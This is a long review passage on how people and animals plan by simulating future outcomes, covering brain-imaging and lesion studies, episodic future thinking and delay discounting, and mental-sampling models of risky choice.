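This is positive if B tends to follow A after the given lag more than A follows B. Repeating the calculation for many lags shows how fast the sequence runs.

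Decoders make many mistakes. Suppose one picks the right picture out of eight 40% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%. If its errors are independent, it gets all three steps of an imagined path right only 0.4³, or about 6%, of the time. Researchers therefore usually have to average over many trials, and the average can't show what somebody considered before one particular choice. The decoder is also limited to the pictures it was trained on, so if a person thinks about something else during the interval, it still compares the activity with those eight.

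Even a perfect decoder would not show whether the simulation it detects causes the choice. A passenger may picture the road ahead as vividly as the driver does without affecting the route. *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice* makes the same point about a model of decision-making whose predictions match activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. That area might carry out the model's calculation, or it might do something else that varies with the calculation, such as a process that depends on how long the person takes to respond.

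### Scenes and body parts

An experiment at New York University applied similar decoding to a two-stage choice. It used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Pictures of scenes and pictures of body parts activate different areas of the visual system, so the researchers could compare activity in those areas to see which of the two a person's brain was representing.

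Twenty people each completed 272 trials. Each trial began with a choice between two faces or between two tools. One face and one tool always led to a pair of scenes, and the other face and tool always led to a pair of body parts. The person then chose one picture from that pair and won either a dollar or nothing. The chances of winning drifted slowly across trials.

Suppose somebody picks the face that leads to the scenes, and wins. If the next trial starts with tools, a planner will favour the tool that leads to the scenes. A model-free learner has learned only about the face, so the win won't affect its choice of tool. People showed a mixture of the two, as in the original two-step task. A win with faces influenced later choices between tools, and vice versa, but the effect was larger when the same kind of picture came up again.

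On a quarter of the trials, the researchers showed two grey boxes in place of the second pair. They did this because the fMRI signal is slow, and the response to a scene shown just after the choice would have blurred into the signal from before it. With grey boxes, any extra activity in the scene area could not have come from seeing a scene in the second pair.

People whose choices looked more like planning also had more activity in the area for the category they were about to reach, compared with the area for the other category (P = 0.036). Because they might have seen a different sequence of pictures, the researchers repeated the test using only trials that followed a visit to the same category, and the result held (P = 0.026). Both results are modest evidence from 20 people. They come from comparing different people, so planners might also differ from the others in some way besides planning.

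Two more results make it less likely that planners were simply paying more attention. People with stronger activity for the coming category had weaker model-free prediction errors in the striatum (correlation −0.73), whereas more attention should have strengthened both signals. Within each person, trials with more activity for the coming category also tended to have a stronger signal of planned value in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (P = 0.041). This is some of the best evidence that people use the outcome they represent to evaluate an option, although a second frontal area showed only a similar trend.

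The experiment counts against one account based on stored values. A person could get the planner's choices by crediting each win, when it arrives, to both the face and the tool that lead to it. But then there would be no need to activate the scene area at the next choice. (Some people may do this as well.)

Activity in the scene area when someone sees a tool could also come from a successor representation. Someone who has learned to represent each tool partly by what follows it would show this activity without simulating the steps, and fMRI is too slow to tell the difference. Brains do seem to hold such predictions. *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex* describes an experiment with dots that appeared in a sequence of places. When people saw only part of the sequence, the researchers found activity for the missing places in the visual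 cortex and the hippocampus, in a predictive pattern like a successor representation.

### Fast replay and step-by-step simulation

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is fast enough to show whether future states become active in order. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2021), people had to keep track of two separate environments that alternated at random. Before a choice, the researchers found rapid replay of possible paths, and replay of the current environment was stronger when planning was more useful. After the outcome, a different pattern seemed to preserve memories of the environment not in use. The link with planning appeared only before the choice, as one would expect if fast replay helps people choose.

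Vikbladh, Russek and Burgess (2024), in *Consolidation of Sequential Planning*, designed a new task to test whether people evaluate untried courses of action by simulating future states one step at a time. A related conference abstract, *Consolidation of Sequential Experience Supports Flexible Model-Based Planning* (2022), measured planning by whether people adjust when rewards change. People using a successor representation can also adjust, so correct choices alone can't show that someone simulated each step. Response times help because only stepping through the states should take longer for more distant outcomes. The 2024 study used both choices and response times to distinguish step-by-step planning from strategies without steps.

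Planning in steps went together with signs of step-by-step simulation in people's brain activity. The researchers traced these signs to the front of the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus. When the same people came back a week later, they planned better, and the signs of step-by-step simulation in the prefrontal cortex had grown stronger. (The network built by Chen and colleagues also reproduces this kind of activity.)

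If people imagine a course of events before they act, how much they can imagine depends on how long each step takes. A tree with two options at each of three steps has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 future states. At one second per state, visiting each once would take 14 seconds. In the original two-step task, people had two seconds for the first choice, which at that speed would be enough for only two states. People would then have to prune heavily or fall back on stored values after a step or two, and the behavioural experiments suggest that they do both.

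Fast replay would allow a much larger search, but it isn't clear that it is the same process as step-by-step simulation. Speculatively, replay might retrieve a familiar path as a unit, while step-by-step simulation builds a new one. The two experiments used different tasks, so a direct comparison would need both measures in the same people.

It is also somewhat unclear what the fast sequences in people are. Reviewers of the study by Eldar and colleagues objected that it cited many studies of replay in the rodent hippocampus without justifying the premise that MEG can detect the same replay in humans. *Learning of distant state predictions by the orbitofrontal cortex in humans* notes that decoders in such work probably rely mainly on activity in the visual cortex, though the hippocampus may drive that activity. Its own fMRI data showed distant future states in the orbitofrontal cortex (behind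 the forehead and above the eyes) but not in the hippocampus.

### A signal of distance

Some findings that people cite as evidence of simulation do not show which future, if any, a person was imagining. In *Human hippocampal theta–gamma coupling coordinates sequential planning during navigation*, Huang, Bisby and colleagues (2026) had 23 people learn a four-by-four grid of images while MEG recorded their brain activity. In each of 100 trials, people saw a goal image for three seconds, waited at their starting image for another three, and then moved one image at a time with four buttons. They took the shortest path on about 87% of trials.

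The researchers measured the strength of theta, a slow brain rhythm, at 2 to 5 cycles a second. While the goal was on the screen, theta in the right hippocampus was stronger the further away the goal was, but only when the person went on to take the shortest path. The researchers suggest that a longer planned sequence produces a stronger rhythm. But theta power is a single number, so it can't show which images a person was thinking about, in what order, or how good one route was compared with another. Theta in the frontal lobe also gets stronger when people simply hold more items in memory.

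In successful trials, theta tracked distance on paths that people had already travelled (P = 0.002) but not detectably on paths with at least one new step (P = 0.72). The researchers concluded that the signal mainly reflects people retrieving familiar routes. If so, it is closer to memory than to making a new plan. People also took longer to set off on unfamiliar paths, where they presumably had more planning to do. However, the difference in how theta tracked distance on familiar and new paths was not itself significant (P = 0.15), so the experiment doesn't establish that the brain treats them differently. Correct and incorrect trials didn't differ significantly either. Once people were moving, theta tracked the remaining distance on new paths as well.

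### Comparing values in monkeys

A planner also has to compare the options, and the clearest recordings of a comparison come from monkeys. Rich and Wallis (2016) recorded from groups of neurons while macaques chose between two pictures, having already learned how much reward each one brought. In their paper, *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, a decoder classified the activity at each moment as one of four levels of value.

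During a single choice, the monkey's brain activity switched back and forth between representing the value of the picture it ended up choosing and the value of the other one. Chen and colleagues, who compared these data with their network, report that the chosen picture's value appeared more often. The activity switched more when the rejected picture was worth more, and less when the chosen one was. It also switched more on trials where the monkey made a mistake. These results are what we would expect if the monkey was weighing the two options and taking longer when their values were close.

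The alternating activity in the monkey is evidence of comparison, but it shows no sign of simulation. The monkey had learned each picture's value from experience, and there were no intermediate states to imagine. A model-free chooser that switches between two stored values could produce the same alternation. Activity in the rat hippocampus alternated in a similar way, but between places rather than values. To show everything a planner does, an experiment would have to find both kinds of activity in one animal, with the value of each place represented just after the place itself.

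Other recordings support the idea that the orbitofrontal cortex compares values. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options one after the other. Many neurons responded to the second option with activity that reflected the difference in value between the two. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes earlier causal evidence that electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex biased or disrupted monkeys' choices. The comparison of values there therefore seems to matter for the decision, wherever the values come from.

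### What happens when the hippocampus is damaged

Causal evidence about the hippocampus comes from patients who have had surgery for epilepsy. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019) tested 19 people after surgeons had removed the front of one temporal lobe, including on average more than half of the hippocampus on that side. They compared these patients with 19 healthy people of similar age and IQ. Everyone did 200 trials of the two-step task, in which each spaceship usually flew to one planet and sometimes to the other.

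Healthy people relied about equally on planning and stored values, whereas the patients relied less on planning and more on stored values (P = 0.043). Carelessness alone wouldn't explain this difference, because it would have weakened both strategies. The patients won as many rewards as the healthy group, but planning brings almost no extra reward in this task.

The same people also had to remember where objects lay in a virtual arena. The patients were worse at using the arena's boundary to remember the objects' locations, a skill that depends on the hippocampus. Healthy people who were good at this also planned more, but the relationship was weaker among the patients. That would make sense if planning and memory for places both normally rely on the hippocampus.

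Patients who had lost more of the right hippocampus planned worse, even after the researchers allowed for the total tissue removed. The size of the damage on the left had no detectable effect. However, only ten patients had surgery on the right, and the right-sided and left-sided groups did not differ significantly. Surgery also removed neighbouring areas such as the amygdala, and years of epilepsy may have affected the rest of the brain. Vikbladh and colleagues call the link to the hippocampus in particular "emphatically tentative".

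Experiments on rats can locate the brain region involved more precisely. In *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017) adapted the two-step task so that rats would make many planned choices in a session. They then temporarily silenced the dorsal hippocampus, which is the upper part of the hippocampus in rats. The rats planned less while it was inactive.

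Rats need long training to learn such a task, and Akam and colleagues have suggested that this training might lead to habits that look like planning. If so, silencing the hippocampus might have disrupted a habit that depends on remembering the last trial. Vikbladh and colleagues argue that the two studies support each other. The rat study locates the effect more precisely, while the patients had little training, so elaborate habits are less likely to explain their choices. In contrast to both studies, earlier researchers had found that damage to the hippocampus hardly affects rats in outcome devaluation, the lever-pressing test in which one food loses its value. The hippocampus may therefore be unnecessary when an action leads directly to its outcome.

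Both studies show that damage to the hippocampus, or at least to the tissue around it, impairs planning in the two-step task, but they don't show when the hippocampus contributes. A successor representation produces the same choices as planning in this task, so a patient who can't store one would choose just like a patient who can't imagine the next planet. The damage is also present both when patients choose and when they learn from an outcome, so the impairment could arise at either time. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by silencing the hippocampus on some trials only between the appearance of the options and the choice, and on others only after the reward. If people or rats simulate at the moment of choice, silencing it before the choice should impair planning even when silencing it after the reward does not.

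## Does imagining an outcome change how much it is worth?

In the two-step task, someone who thinks ahead only has to predict whether they will win a reward such as a coin, because they already know what a coin is worth. But someone choosing between a packet of crisps now and dinner on a river boat next month also has to judge how good the dinner would be, perhaps by imagining it. If that judgement depends on how well they imagine the dinner, simulation both predicts which outcomes might follow and affects the scores that go into the expected reward.

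Psychologists use the term *episodic future thinking* for imagining a specific personal event that might happen in the future. People build these events from pieces of past experience, according to *Episodic future thinking and episodic counterfactual thinking* (2022), so memory damage should make them harder to imagine.

### Pictures and words

Lebreton, Bertoux and colleagues (2013), in *A Critical Role for the Hippocampus in the Valuation of Imagined Outcomes*, tested whether people value a reward more when they imagine it in more detail. Volunteers in Paris chose between a modest reward now and a better one in a month, a year or ten years. The rewards were food, cultural outings and sports events, from a packet of crisps to breakfast at the Eiffel Tower. Some came with a picture and a short description, and others with only the description. Volunteers could judge the pictured rewards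 largely by looking at them, but had to imagine the ones they only read about.

The most important trials offered a choice between an immediate reward shown in a picture and a delayed reward described only in words. This resembles ordinary temptation, where a person can see the cake but has to imagine the benefit of refusing it. In the control trials, either both rewards had pictures or neither did.

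In a pilot experiment, 15 people made these choices, then rated how much they liked each reward and how many details they had imagined when they read about it. They gave higher ratings to the rewards they had imagined in more detail, and were more willing to wait for them. But Lebreton and colleagues acknowledge that people may imagine more about things they already like.

Another 20 people made the choices in an fMRI scanner, though the researchers excluded one who always chose the option on the right. Parts of the prefrontal cortex were more active when people chose the delayed reward, whether or not the rewards had pictures. The left hippocampus was more active when people chose the delayed reward only if the immediate reward had a picture and the delayed one didn't. People who showed a larger increase there chose the delayed reward more often in those trials.

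The researchers expected no difference in the hippocampus when neither reward had a picture, because people then have to imagine both. They left out trials that showed the delayed reward as a picture and described the immediate one in words, reasoning that nobody faces such choices in real life. Those trials could have shown more directly whether the hippocampus helps people choose imagined rewards or helps them resist something they can see.

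People with denser grey matter in the left hippocampus also tended to choose the described reward more often. This result is weaker because it comes from 18 people and would not be significant on the more usual two-sided test.

### Patients with Alzheimer's disease

None of this shows that the hippocampus makes imagined rewards more attractive, since its activity could be a by-product of liking them. So Lebreton and colleagues studied people with Alzheimer's disease, which damages the hippocampus. If these patients can't imagine a delayed reward well, they should choose it less often when it has no picture, but behave more normally when both rewards have pictures.

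The first experiment compared 20 people with Alzheimer's, 14 with a form of dementia that mainly affects the prefrontal cortex, and 20 healthy older people. The key test, of whether removing the picture of the delayed reward affected the groups differently, was not significant (p = 0.14). In separate analyses of each group, removing the picture had a significant effect only in the Alzheimer's patients. This is weak evidence that the groups differ, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the difference between them is not significant. The patients with prefrontal damage were more impatient than healthy people whether or not the delayed reward had a picture.

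Many patients had found the sports and cultural outings awkward given their health, and ten years was a long time for them to wait. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with only food, and delays of a day, a month or five years. They recruited 15 new Alzheimer's patients and 15 healthy people. This time the groups differed significantly in how much the missing picture affected them (p < 0.01). The patients were about six years older on average, but adjusting for age didn't remove the difference.

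The second experiment is good evidence that Alzheimer's disease makes it harder to value a reward that isn't shown in a picture. It is less clear that the hippocampus is responsible. Lebreton and colleagues point out that their patients also had damage elsewhere, particularly in the parietal cortex, and that the patient study alone can't establish the role of the hippocampus. They also took the brain measurements mostly from other patients at the same hospital, so they couldn't check whether the people with the most hippocampal damage were the most impatient.

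### How to measure impatience

*Delay discounting* is the fall in a reward's present worth the longer a person must wait for it. Experimenters measure it by finding the smaller immediate reward that a person values as much as a larger later one. In *Evaluating Future Thinking Priming Effects on Delay Discounting Among Young Adult Drinkers*, García-Rangel, Reyes-Huerta and colleagues (2025) first offered each person $4,000 now or $8,000 in a month. If the person preferred to wait, the immediate offer rose to $6,000, and if not, it fell to $2,000. After eight choices with smaller and smaller adjustments, the immediate offer was close to what the delayed money was worth to that person.

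Researchers usually summarise the results with a hyperbolic formula:

V = R/(1 + kD)

Here R is the size of the reward, D is the delay in days, V is the present worth and k is how steeply the person discounts. If k is 0.01, €40 in 100 days is worth

40/(1 + 0.01 × 100) = €20

so this person would rather have €25 now. Now suppose both payments move 200 days further away. The €25 is worth 25/3, or about €8.33, and the €40 is worth 40/4, or €10. The person now plans to wait for the larger payment, but will change their mind when the smaller one is available at once. An agent that multiplies every reward by γ for each step of delay never reverses its preference in this way, because an extra 200 days reduces both values by the same proportion.

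In *It will be worth it, in the end*, Newall and Peacey (2026) propose a different explanation for impatience. In their model, people discount at a constant rate but value only what they have mentally simulated, and they simulate only so far ahead. Someone who simulates only 60 days ahead gives no weight to €40 in 100 days. This is like a planner that searches to a fixed depth and treats everything beyond it as worth zero.

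The model implies that people could become more patient just by thinking further ahead. Newall and Peacey offer the model as a theory for others to test, but they mention one study in which people completed a story about a man called Bill who wakes up and thinks about his future. Heroin users looked nine days ahead on average, while similar people who did not use heroin looked 4.7 years ahead. This fits the model, though it doesn't show that a short horizon causes addiction.

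### Reminders of the future

In *Episodic future thinking reduces reward delay discounting*, Peters and Büchel (2010) asked people to choose between money now and money later. People discounted the later money less when they saw reminders of events in their own future as they chose, and the more imagery they experienced, the more their preferences changed.

*A Reduction in Delay Discounting by Using Episodic Future Imagination* (Hu, Kleinschmidt and colleagues, 2017) replicated the effect with 22 people. Each person prepared two realistic future events for each of six delays, from one week to a year, and described them in an interview. In the scanner, they chose between €20 today and a larger sum later. On half the trials, a cue word reminded them of one of their events, and they imagined it in as much detail as possible. They chose the later sum more often on those trials.

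*Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, a meta-analysis by Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, covers the largest set of results, from 48 articles with 3,882 participants. On average, imagining the future made people more patient by 0.44 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who imagined the future was more patient than about 67% of people who did not. The effect was similar for choices about money and choices about health.

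The true effect may be smaller, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results. One correction for this reduced the estimate to 0.30, which would put the average person ahead of about 62% of the comparison group. The unpublished studies had an average effect of 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Some other checks found no sign of publication bias.

| Studies in the meta-analysis | Average effect |
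|---|---|
| People imagined positive events | 0.52 |
| People imagined neutral events | 0.18 (not significant) |
| People imagined negative events | −0.18 (not significant) |
| The event involved the delayed reward or its benefits | 0.71 |
| The event was any other future event | 0.39 |
| Comparison group thought about the future in general terms | 0.55 |
| Comparison group imagined past or present events | 0.43 |

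We would expect the effect of 0.71 if people find out what a reward is worth by imagining it. Someone who pictures spending €40 on a meal has a better idea of what the money would bring them. The effect of 0.39 is harder to explain this way. A person learns nothing about the value of €40 in June by imagining a friend's wedding that month, but imagining it still seems to make them more willing to wait for the money. O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018), in *Mix and Match*, also found that the imagined events didn't need to match the delays in the choices. So part of the effect may come from a general shift of attention towards the future, or from being in a good mood.

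*Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting* suggests that imagining something other than the present situation, even if it is not in the future, could be enough to reduce discounting. Recalling past events seems less reliable. In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) found that it reduced discounting by one common measure but not another in their first experiment, and the effect did not hold up in a later one.

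### A better reward or a shorter wait?

In the formula, imagining the future could make a delayed reward more attractive by raising R or by lowering k. Researchers often report the change as a fall in k, but a single choice can't separate the two. The person for whom €40 in 100 days is worth €20 has a k of 0.01. If imagining the future lowers k to 0.005, the €40 is worth about €26.67, and the person waits for it instead of taking €25. The person would make the same choice if k stayed at 0.01 and the €40 felt like €53.33.

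Shorter delays would distinguish these possibilities. With a delay of ten days, the €40 starts out worth €36.36. Lowering k raises that value only to €38.10, while raising R raises it to €48.48.

Lebreton and colleagues favour the view that imagining a reward raises its estimated value, R. In their experiments, people who discounted money steeply also tended to discount meals and outings steeply, which suggests a general trait. The effect of imagining a reward in detail seemed to be separate from this trait and didn't depend on the delay. But their volunteers imagined the reward itself, so a cue about another event, such as a friend's wedding, might work differently.

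### Failures and guesses

Some recent experiments have found no effect. García-Rangel and colleagues tested 86 young drinkers in Mexico. Those who wrote sentences about themselves using words such as "future" and "willpower" became no more patient than those who used unrelated words. But writing such sentences is a much weaker exercise than imagining a particular event.

Future thinking failed more worryingly in health economics, where researchers ask people how many years of good health they would accept in place of a longer life in poor health. The answers depend partly on how people feel about distant years. In *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025), future thinking had no significant effect on when people preferred to have their healthy years. Perhaps imagining one pleasant event does little to help someone value a whole decade.

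The effect has also been replicated. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* (2022) reports attempts to replicate three previously reported influences on patience. Imagining future events had an effect, but thinking about death or poverty did not.

Participants might also guess that the experimenter wants them to be patient, and choose accordingly. In a study of smokers, *Episodic future thinking reduces delay discounting and cigarette demand*, those who imagined future events were better than the comparison group at guessing the hypothesis, but the effect remained after the researchers accounted for this.

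Rösch and colleagues rated how easily participants in each study could have guessed its purpose. The effect of imagining the future was largest, at 0.53, where guessing was least likely, compared with 0.20 where it was moderately likely and 0.38 where it was most likely. They also describe an experiment in which the comparison group got stronger hints about what the experimenter wanted, and imagining the future still had a larger effect. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain most of the result, at least in the laboratory. It is less clear how long the effect lasts after the reminders stop.

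### Choosing for the future without being able to imagine it

People with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus have great difficulty imagining future events, but several studies have found that they discount future money at normal rates, as O'Connell, Christakou and Chakrabarti (2015) point out in *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices*. This suggests that people don't have to imagine a future reward to value it, since otherwise these patients should be extremely impatient.

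Their explanation is that valuing a reward may require only a rough sense of how good it would feel, not a full scene with a time and place. They suggest that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, could supply this feeling without much help from memory. People with damage to that area do discount future rewards more steeply.

This can be reconciled with the findings of Lebreton and colleagues. A person can tell that €40 is more than €20 without imagining anything, but a meal described in words has no number to compare. On this view, amnesia should impair choices between meals more than choices between sums of money. Comparing the amnesic patients with the Alzheimer's patients cannot confirm this, because the two groups have different kinds of brain damage.

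The evidence about Alzheimer's itself is also thin. *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* (Dubois, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with the disease generally prefer immediate rewards more strongly than healthy people do, and imagine the future in less detail. But the review found only one study that measured both in the same patients. Among its 40 patients, those who imagined less specific events also discounted more steeply, but the disease could cause both problems separately as it gets worse.

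Two studies published in 2015 asked whether reminders of the future make people with amnesia more patient, and got opposite results. Kwan and colleagues found that cues about personal future events could reduce discounting even in people whose ability to imagine such events was badly impaired. Palombo and colleagues found that patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes did not benefit from imagining the future, although healthy people did. (Rösch and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that cues don't help, but this fits only the one by Palombo and colleagues.)

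Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Palombo and colleagues had people imagine spending the delayed money, which requires them to make up a new scene. A cue about a personal event can also remind someone of a fact. For example, a person may know that their daughter is getting married in June without being able to picture the wedding, and knowing this might be enough to make June seem more important. In a later study, Palombo and colleagues found that people with amnesia could become more patient by thinking about the future in a more factual way. So imagining a scene is probably only one way to give the future more weight.

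### Values that come from imagination

People can also put a value on things they have never experienced. In 2013 Barron, Dolan and Behrens asked people to evaluate foods they had never tasted, each a combination of two familiar ones, such as jelly made from tea. The participants could not have learned the value of these foods from past reward, so a simple model-free learner would have no stored value for them.

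The researchers used the fact that brain cells respond less strongly when something activates them twice in quick succession. After people had imagined a new food, such as tea jelly, brain scans suggested that the same cells in the hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex responded to both ingredients. People had apparently activated both memories together to work out what the combination would be like. They might still have valued the food by a shortcut, such as averaging how much they liked each ingredient, so the result doesn't prove that they imagined the taste.

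Imagining can also change how much people value things they already know. Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019), in *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, asked participants to list 100 places and 150 people they knew and rate how much they liked each. For each participant, the researchers picked 28 places the participant felt neutral about, then paired half with people the participant liked and half with people the participant disliked. Participants imagined meeting each person at the paired place, three times per pair, and then rated the places again.

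Participants liked places more after imagining meeting people they liked there, even though nothing had happened at any of the places. Their liking increased more for these places than for those they had paired with people they disliked. The effect appeared in 18 people in a scanner and again in a preregistered replication with 30 people. In the scanner, stronger activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex during an imagined meeting predicted a larger rise in liking for the place.

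Participants also came to like the places where they had imagined meeting people they disliked, though the increase was smaller. This may be because thinking about any place several times makes it more appealing. Benoit and colleagues didn't include neutral people for comparison, so they couldn't measure this effect. The experiment therefore shows that the imagined company affected how people felt about a place, but not that imagining an unpleasant meeting makes a place less attractive.

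In 2025 Dabas, Benoit and colleagues connected this kind of change to prediction errors. People imagined pleasant or unpleasant encounters with acquaintances they had felt neutral about, and later preferred the ones they had imagined meeting pleasantly. Activity in the ventral striatum, which also responds to surprising real rewards, reflected how much better or worse an imagined encounter was than the person had expected. People may therefore learn from imagined encounters much as they do from real ones. Imagining a pleasant lunch with a colleague, for example, could raise that colleague's stored value.

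This complicates the dispute over simulation and stored values, because a person may later choose the colleague's company from a stored value alone, but that value came from a simulation. If the colleague is dull, imagining more lunches makes the stored value less accurate. Benoit and colleagues warn that exaggerated imaginings could leave people with a view of the world that no longer matches their experience, and suggest that this may contribute to anxiety and depression.

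### How well people predict their feelings

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have argued since the 1990s that people are often wrong about how future events will make them feel. In a 1998 study, they and their colleagues asked young academics how happy they would be in the years after a decision about tenure, a permanent university post. The academics expected to be much less happy if they didn't get it. But people who had been denied tenure were not detectably less happy than those who had received it. The predictions and the reports of actual happiness came from different people, though later studies followed the same people from prediction to outcome.

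In 2007 Gilbert and Wilson described four reasons people mispredict how future events will make them feel. People imagine the future using memories of unusual events, such as their worst traffic jam. They leave out minor details that would affect how they feel. They concentrate on the first moments of an event and forget that they would get used to it. They also overlook differences between their present situation and the future one, as when a hungry shopper buys too much food.

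An agent can't fix these errors by running more rollouts. If a driver imagines 100 jams, all based on the worst one, the average settles on the wrong number.

Levine and colleagues challenged part of this account in 2012. They argued that in many studies, people predict how they will feel about an event but later report how they feel in general. Someone whose candidate just lost an election may be as upset about the result as they predicted, but report a good mood overall because they are having lunch with friends.

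Levine and colleagues asked people to predict how strongly they would feel about an election or an exam grade, and how they would feel in general. People accurately predicted their feelings about the event but overestimated their feelings in general. Most people had misunderstood the general question as asking how they would feel while thinking about the event. Explaining the question reduced the error.

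Wilson and Gilbert replied the following year that the bias was "alive and well". They said Levine and colleagues had overlooked many published studies that contradicted their conclusion, and they criticised how the group had combined earlier results. The challenge seems to explain only part of the error. Which question matters depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to spend years pursuing tenure should care how happy they will be on an ordinary day, when they probably won't be thinking about tenure.

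Errors in predicting feelings don't always lead to bad choices. Suppose a person expects a concert to be worth 9 and a dinner to be worth 6, when the true values are 6 and 4. They overestimate both by half but still choose the better one. A bad choice is more likely when they imagine only one of the options. If a cake in front of them is worth 5 and they judge it correctly, they will give it up for the dinner, which they expect to be worth 6 but is worth only 4.

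Imagining the future more vividly could make this mistake more common. In discussing their own results, Rösch and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how strong and lasting the pleasure of a reward will be, so future thinking may sometimes lead them to overvalue the future. Waiting is also a poor choice if the larger reward may never arrive. But if someone discounts future rewards too steeply, exaggerating the reward could bring their estimate of its present worth closer to what it should be.

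## Do people weigh imagined outcomes by expected reward?

Someone who knows how good each possible outcome of an action would be still has to combine these judgements into one score. Expected reward does this by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. Psychologists usually test whether people do the same by offering them gambles, because a gamble's payoffs and odds can be stated exactly.

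Take a choice between a sure £2 and a gamble that pays £101 with probability 0.01 and £1 otherwise. The expected values are equal:

(0.01 × 101) + (0.99 × 1) = £2

Instead of doing this sum, people may use *mental sampling*, in which they bring some of an option's possible outcomes to mind, one at a time, and judge the option by those. Someone who imagines ten fair draws from this gamble has about a 90% chance of never drawing the £101 (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904), and the gamble then looks worth only £1. If the £101 comes up once, the gamble looks worth £11. So people who imagine ten draws would take the gamble about one time in ten. They would have to imagine 69 draws to take it half the time.

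*Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (Spicer, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in an earlier experiment took this gamble 52% of the time. Someone who worked out the expected values would be indifferent and might also take it about half the time, but small, fair samples of the outcomes can't explain the result.

### Which outcomes come to mind

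Theories of mental sampling disagree about which outcomes people imagine and when they stop. In *decision field theory*, which dates from 1993, people imagine each outcome as often as it would really happen. Deng, Kellen and Hotaling (2026), in *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making*, describe the process step by step. The person imagines one outcome of each option and adds the difference to a running total:

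new total = old total + (imagined gamble payoff − sure payoff)

Each imagined £1 lowers the total by 1, and each imagined £101 raises it by 99. The person stops when the total reaches a set limit above or below zero. With a limit of 10, they take the sure £2 after imagining ten £1s in a row, but choose the gamble if they imagine a single £101 before then. They again choose the gamble about 10% of the time. A more careful person, with a limit of 50, would choose it about 40% of the time.

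A later version of the theory allows for distraction. A distracted person gives every outcome the same chance of coming to mind, however unlikely it is. Someone distracted a tenth of the time imagines the £101 in (0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 5.9% of samples. With a limit of 10, this person takes the gamble about 46% of the time, which is close to what people do.

BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, combines samples with the true expected value. According to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), it scores one option's advantage over another as

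difference in expected value + difference in sampled value + random error

For each sample, the person uses one of four methods: drawing an outcome according to the true probabilities, treating all outcomes as equally likely, looking only at the worst outcome, or noting only whether the outcome is a gain or a loss. The £101 gamble and the sure £2 have the same expected value. Drawing by the true probabilities usually favours the sure £2, and looking only at the worst outcome always favours it. Treating £101 and £1 as equally likely makes the gamble look far better, and noting only gains and losses produces a tie.

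In *Decision by sampling*, a person instead values a payoff by its rank among the amounts they remember. Suppose somebody remembers £1.50, £5, £20, £40 and £80. They value £1 at 0, £2 at 0.2 because it is higher than one of the five amounts, and £101 at 1. If the person weights these ranks by probability, the gamble scores 0.01, less than the 0.2 for the sure £2. Someone who remembers only amounts above £10 would value both £1 and £2 at 0, and so should take the gamble.

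According to *query theory*, people choose by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "why take the gamble?" and "why take the sure money?" Answering one question makes it harder to think of answers to the next, so the order affects the choice. Sellers ask for more than buyers offer because sellers think first about the advantages of a purchase, while buyers think first about its drawbacks.

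### Looking for extremes on purpose

In *utility-weighted sampling*, rare but important outcomes come to mind more often than they happen. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that this is the best way to use a few samples. In one of their examples, Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, someone who samples outcomes in proportion to their probability needs 51 samples to be 99.99% sure of declining to play. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, 700,000 such samples miss it about half the time.

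The remedy is to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how much they matter. For a choice between two options, the formula is

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − u(alternative)|

Here p(o) is the true probability of outcome o, q(o) is how often it comes to mind, and the last part is the difference in utility between o and what the other option would give. If utility is just money, the £101 gets a weight of 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 and the £1 gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so each comes to mind half the time.

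A person who simply averaged these samples would value the gamble at about £51. To correct for the over-sampling, the person weights each imagined outcome by p/q, which is 0.02 for the £101 and 1.98 for the £1. One sample of each then gives

(0.02 × 101 + 1.98 × 1) / (0.02 + 1.98) = £2

This estimate is exactly right after only two samples, but half the time both samples are of the same outcome, and the estimate is then £101 or £1. It takes many samples for the estimate to vary much less than one from fair sampling. The correction also cancels out the size of each difference, so the person can just count how many imagined outcomes favour each option. For the £101 gamble, the count is equally likely to favour either option, as it should be when the options are equally good.

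One objection is that people can't know which outcomes matter until they have evaluated them. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people can rely on memory to pick out these outcomes in advance, because extreme experiences leave stronger traces and so come to mind more easily. This explanation is plausible for a driver who remembers a crash, but less so for someone who has just read about a gamble for the first time.

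| Theory | Chance that a sample of the gamble is the £101 | When sampling stops |
|---|---|---|
| Decision field theory | 1% | when one option is far enough ahead |
| The same, distracted a tenth of the time | 5.9% | when one option is far enough ahead |
| Utility-weighted sampling | 50% | after a fixed number of samples |
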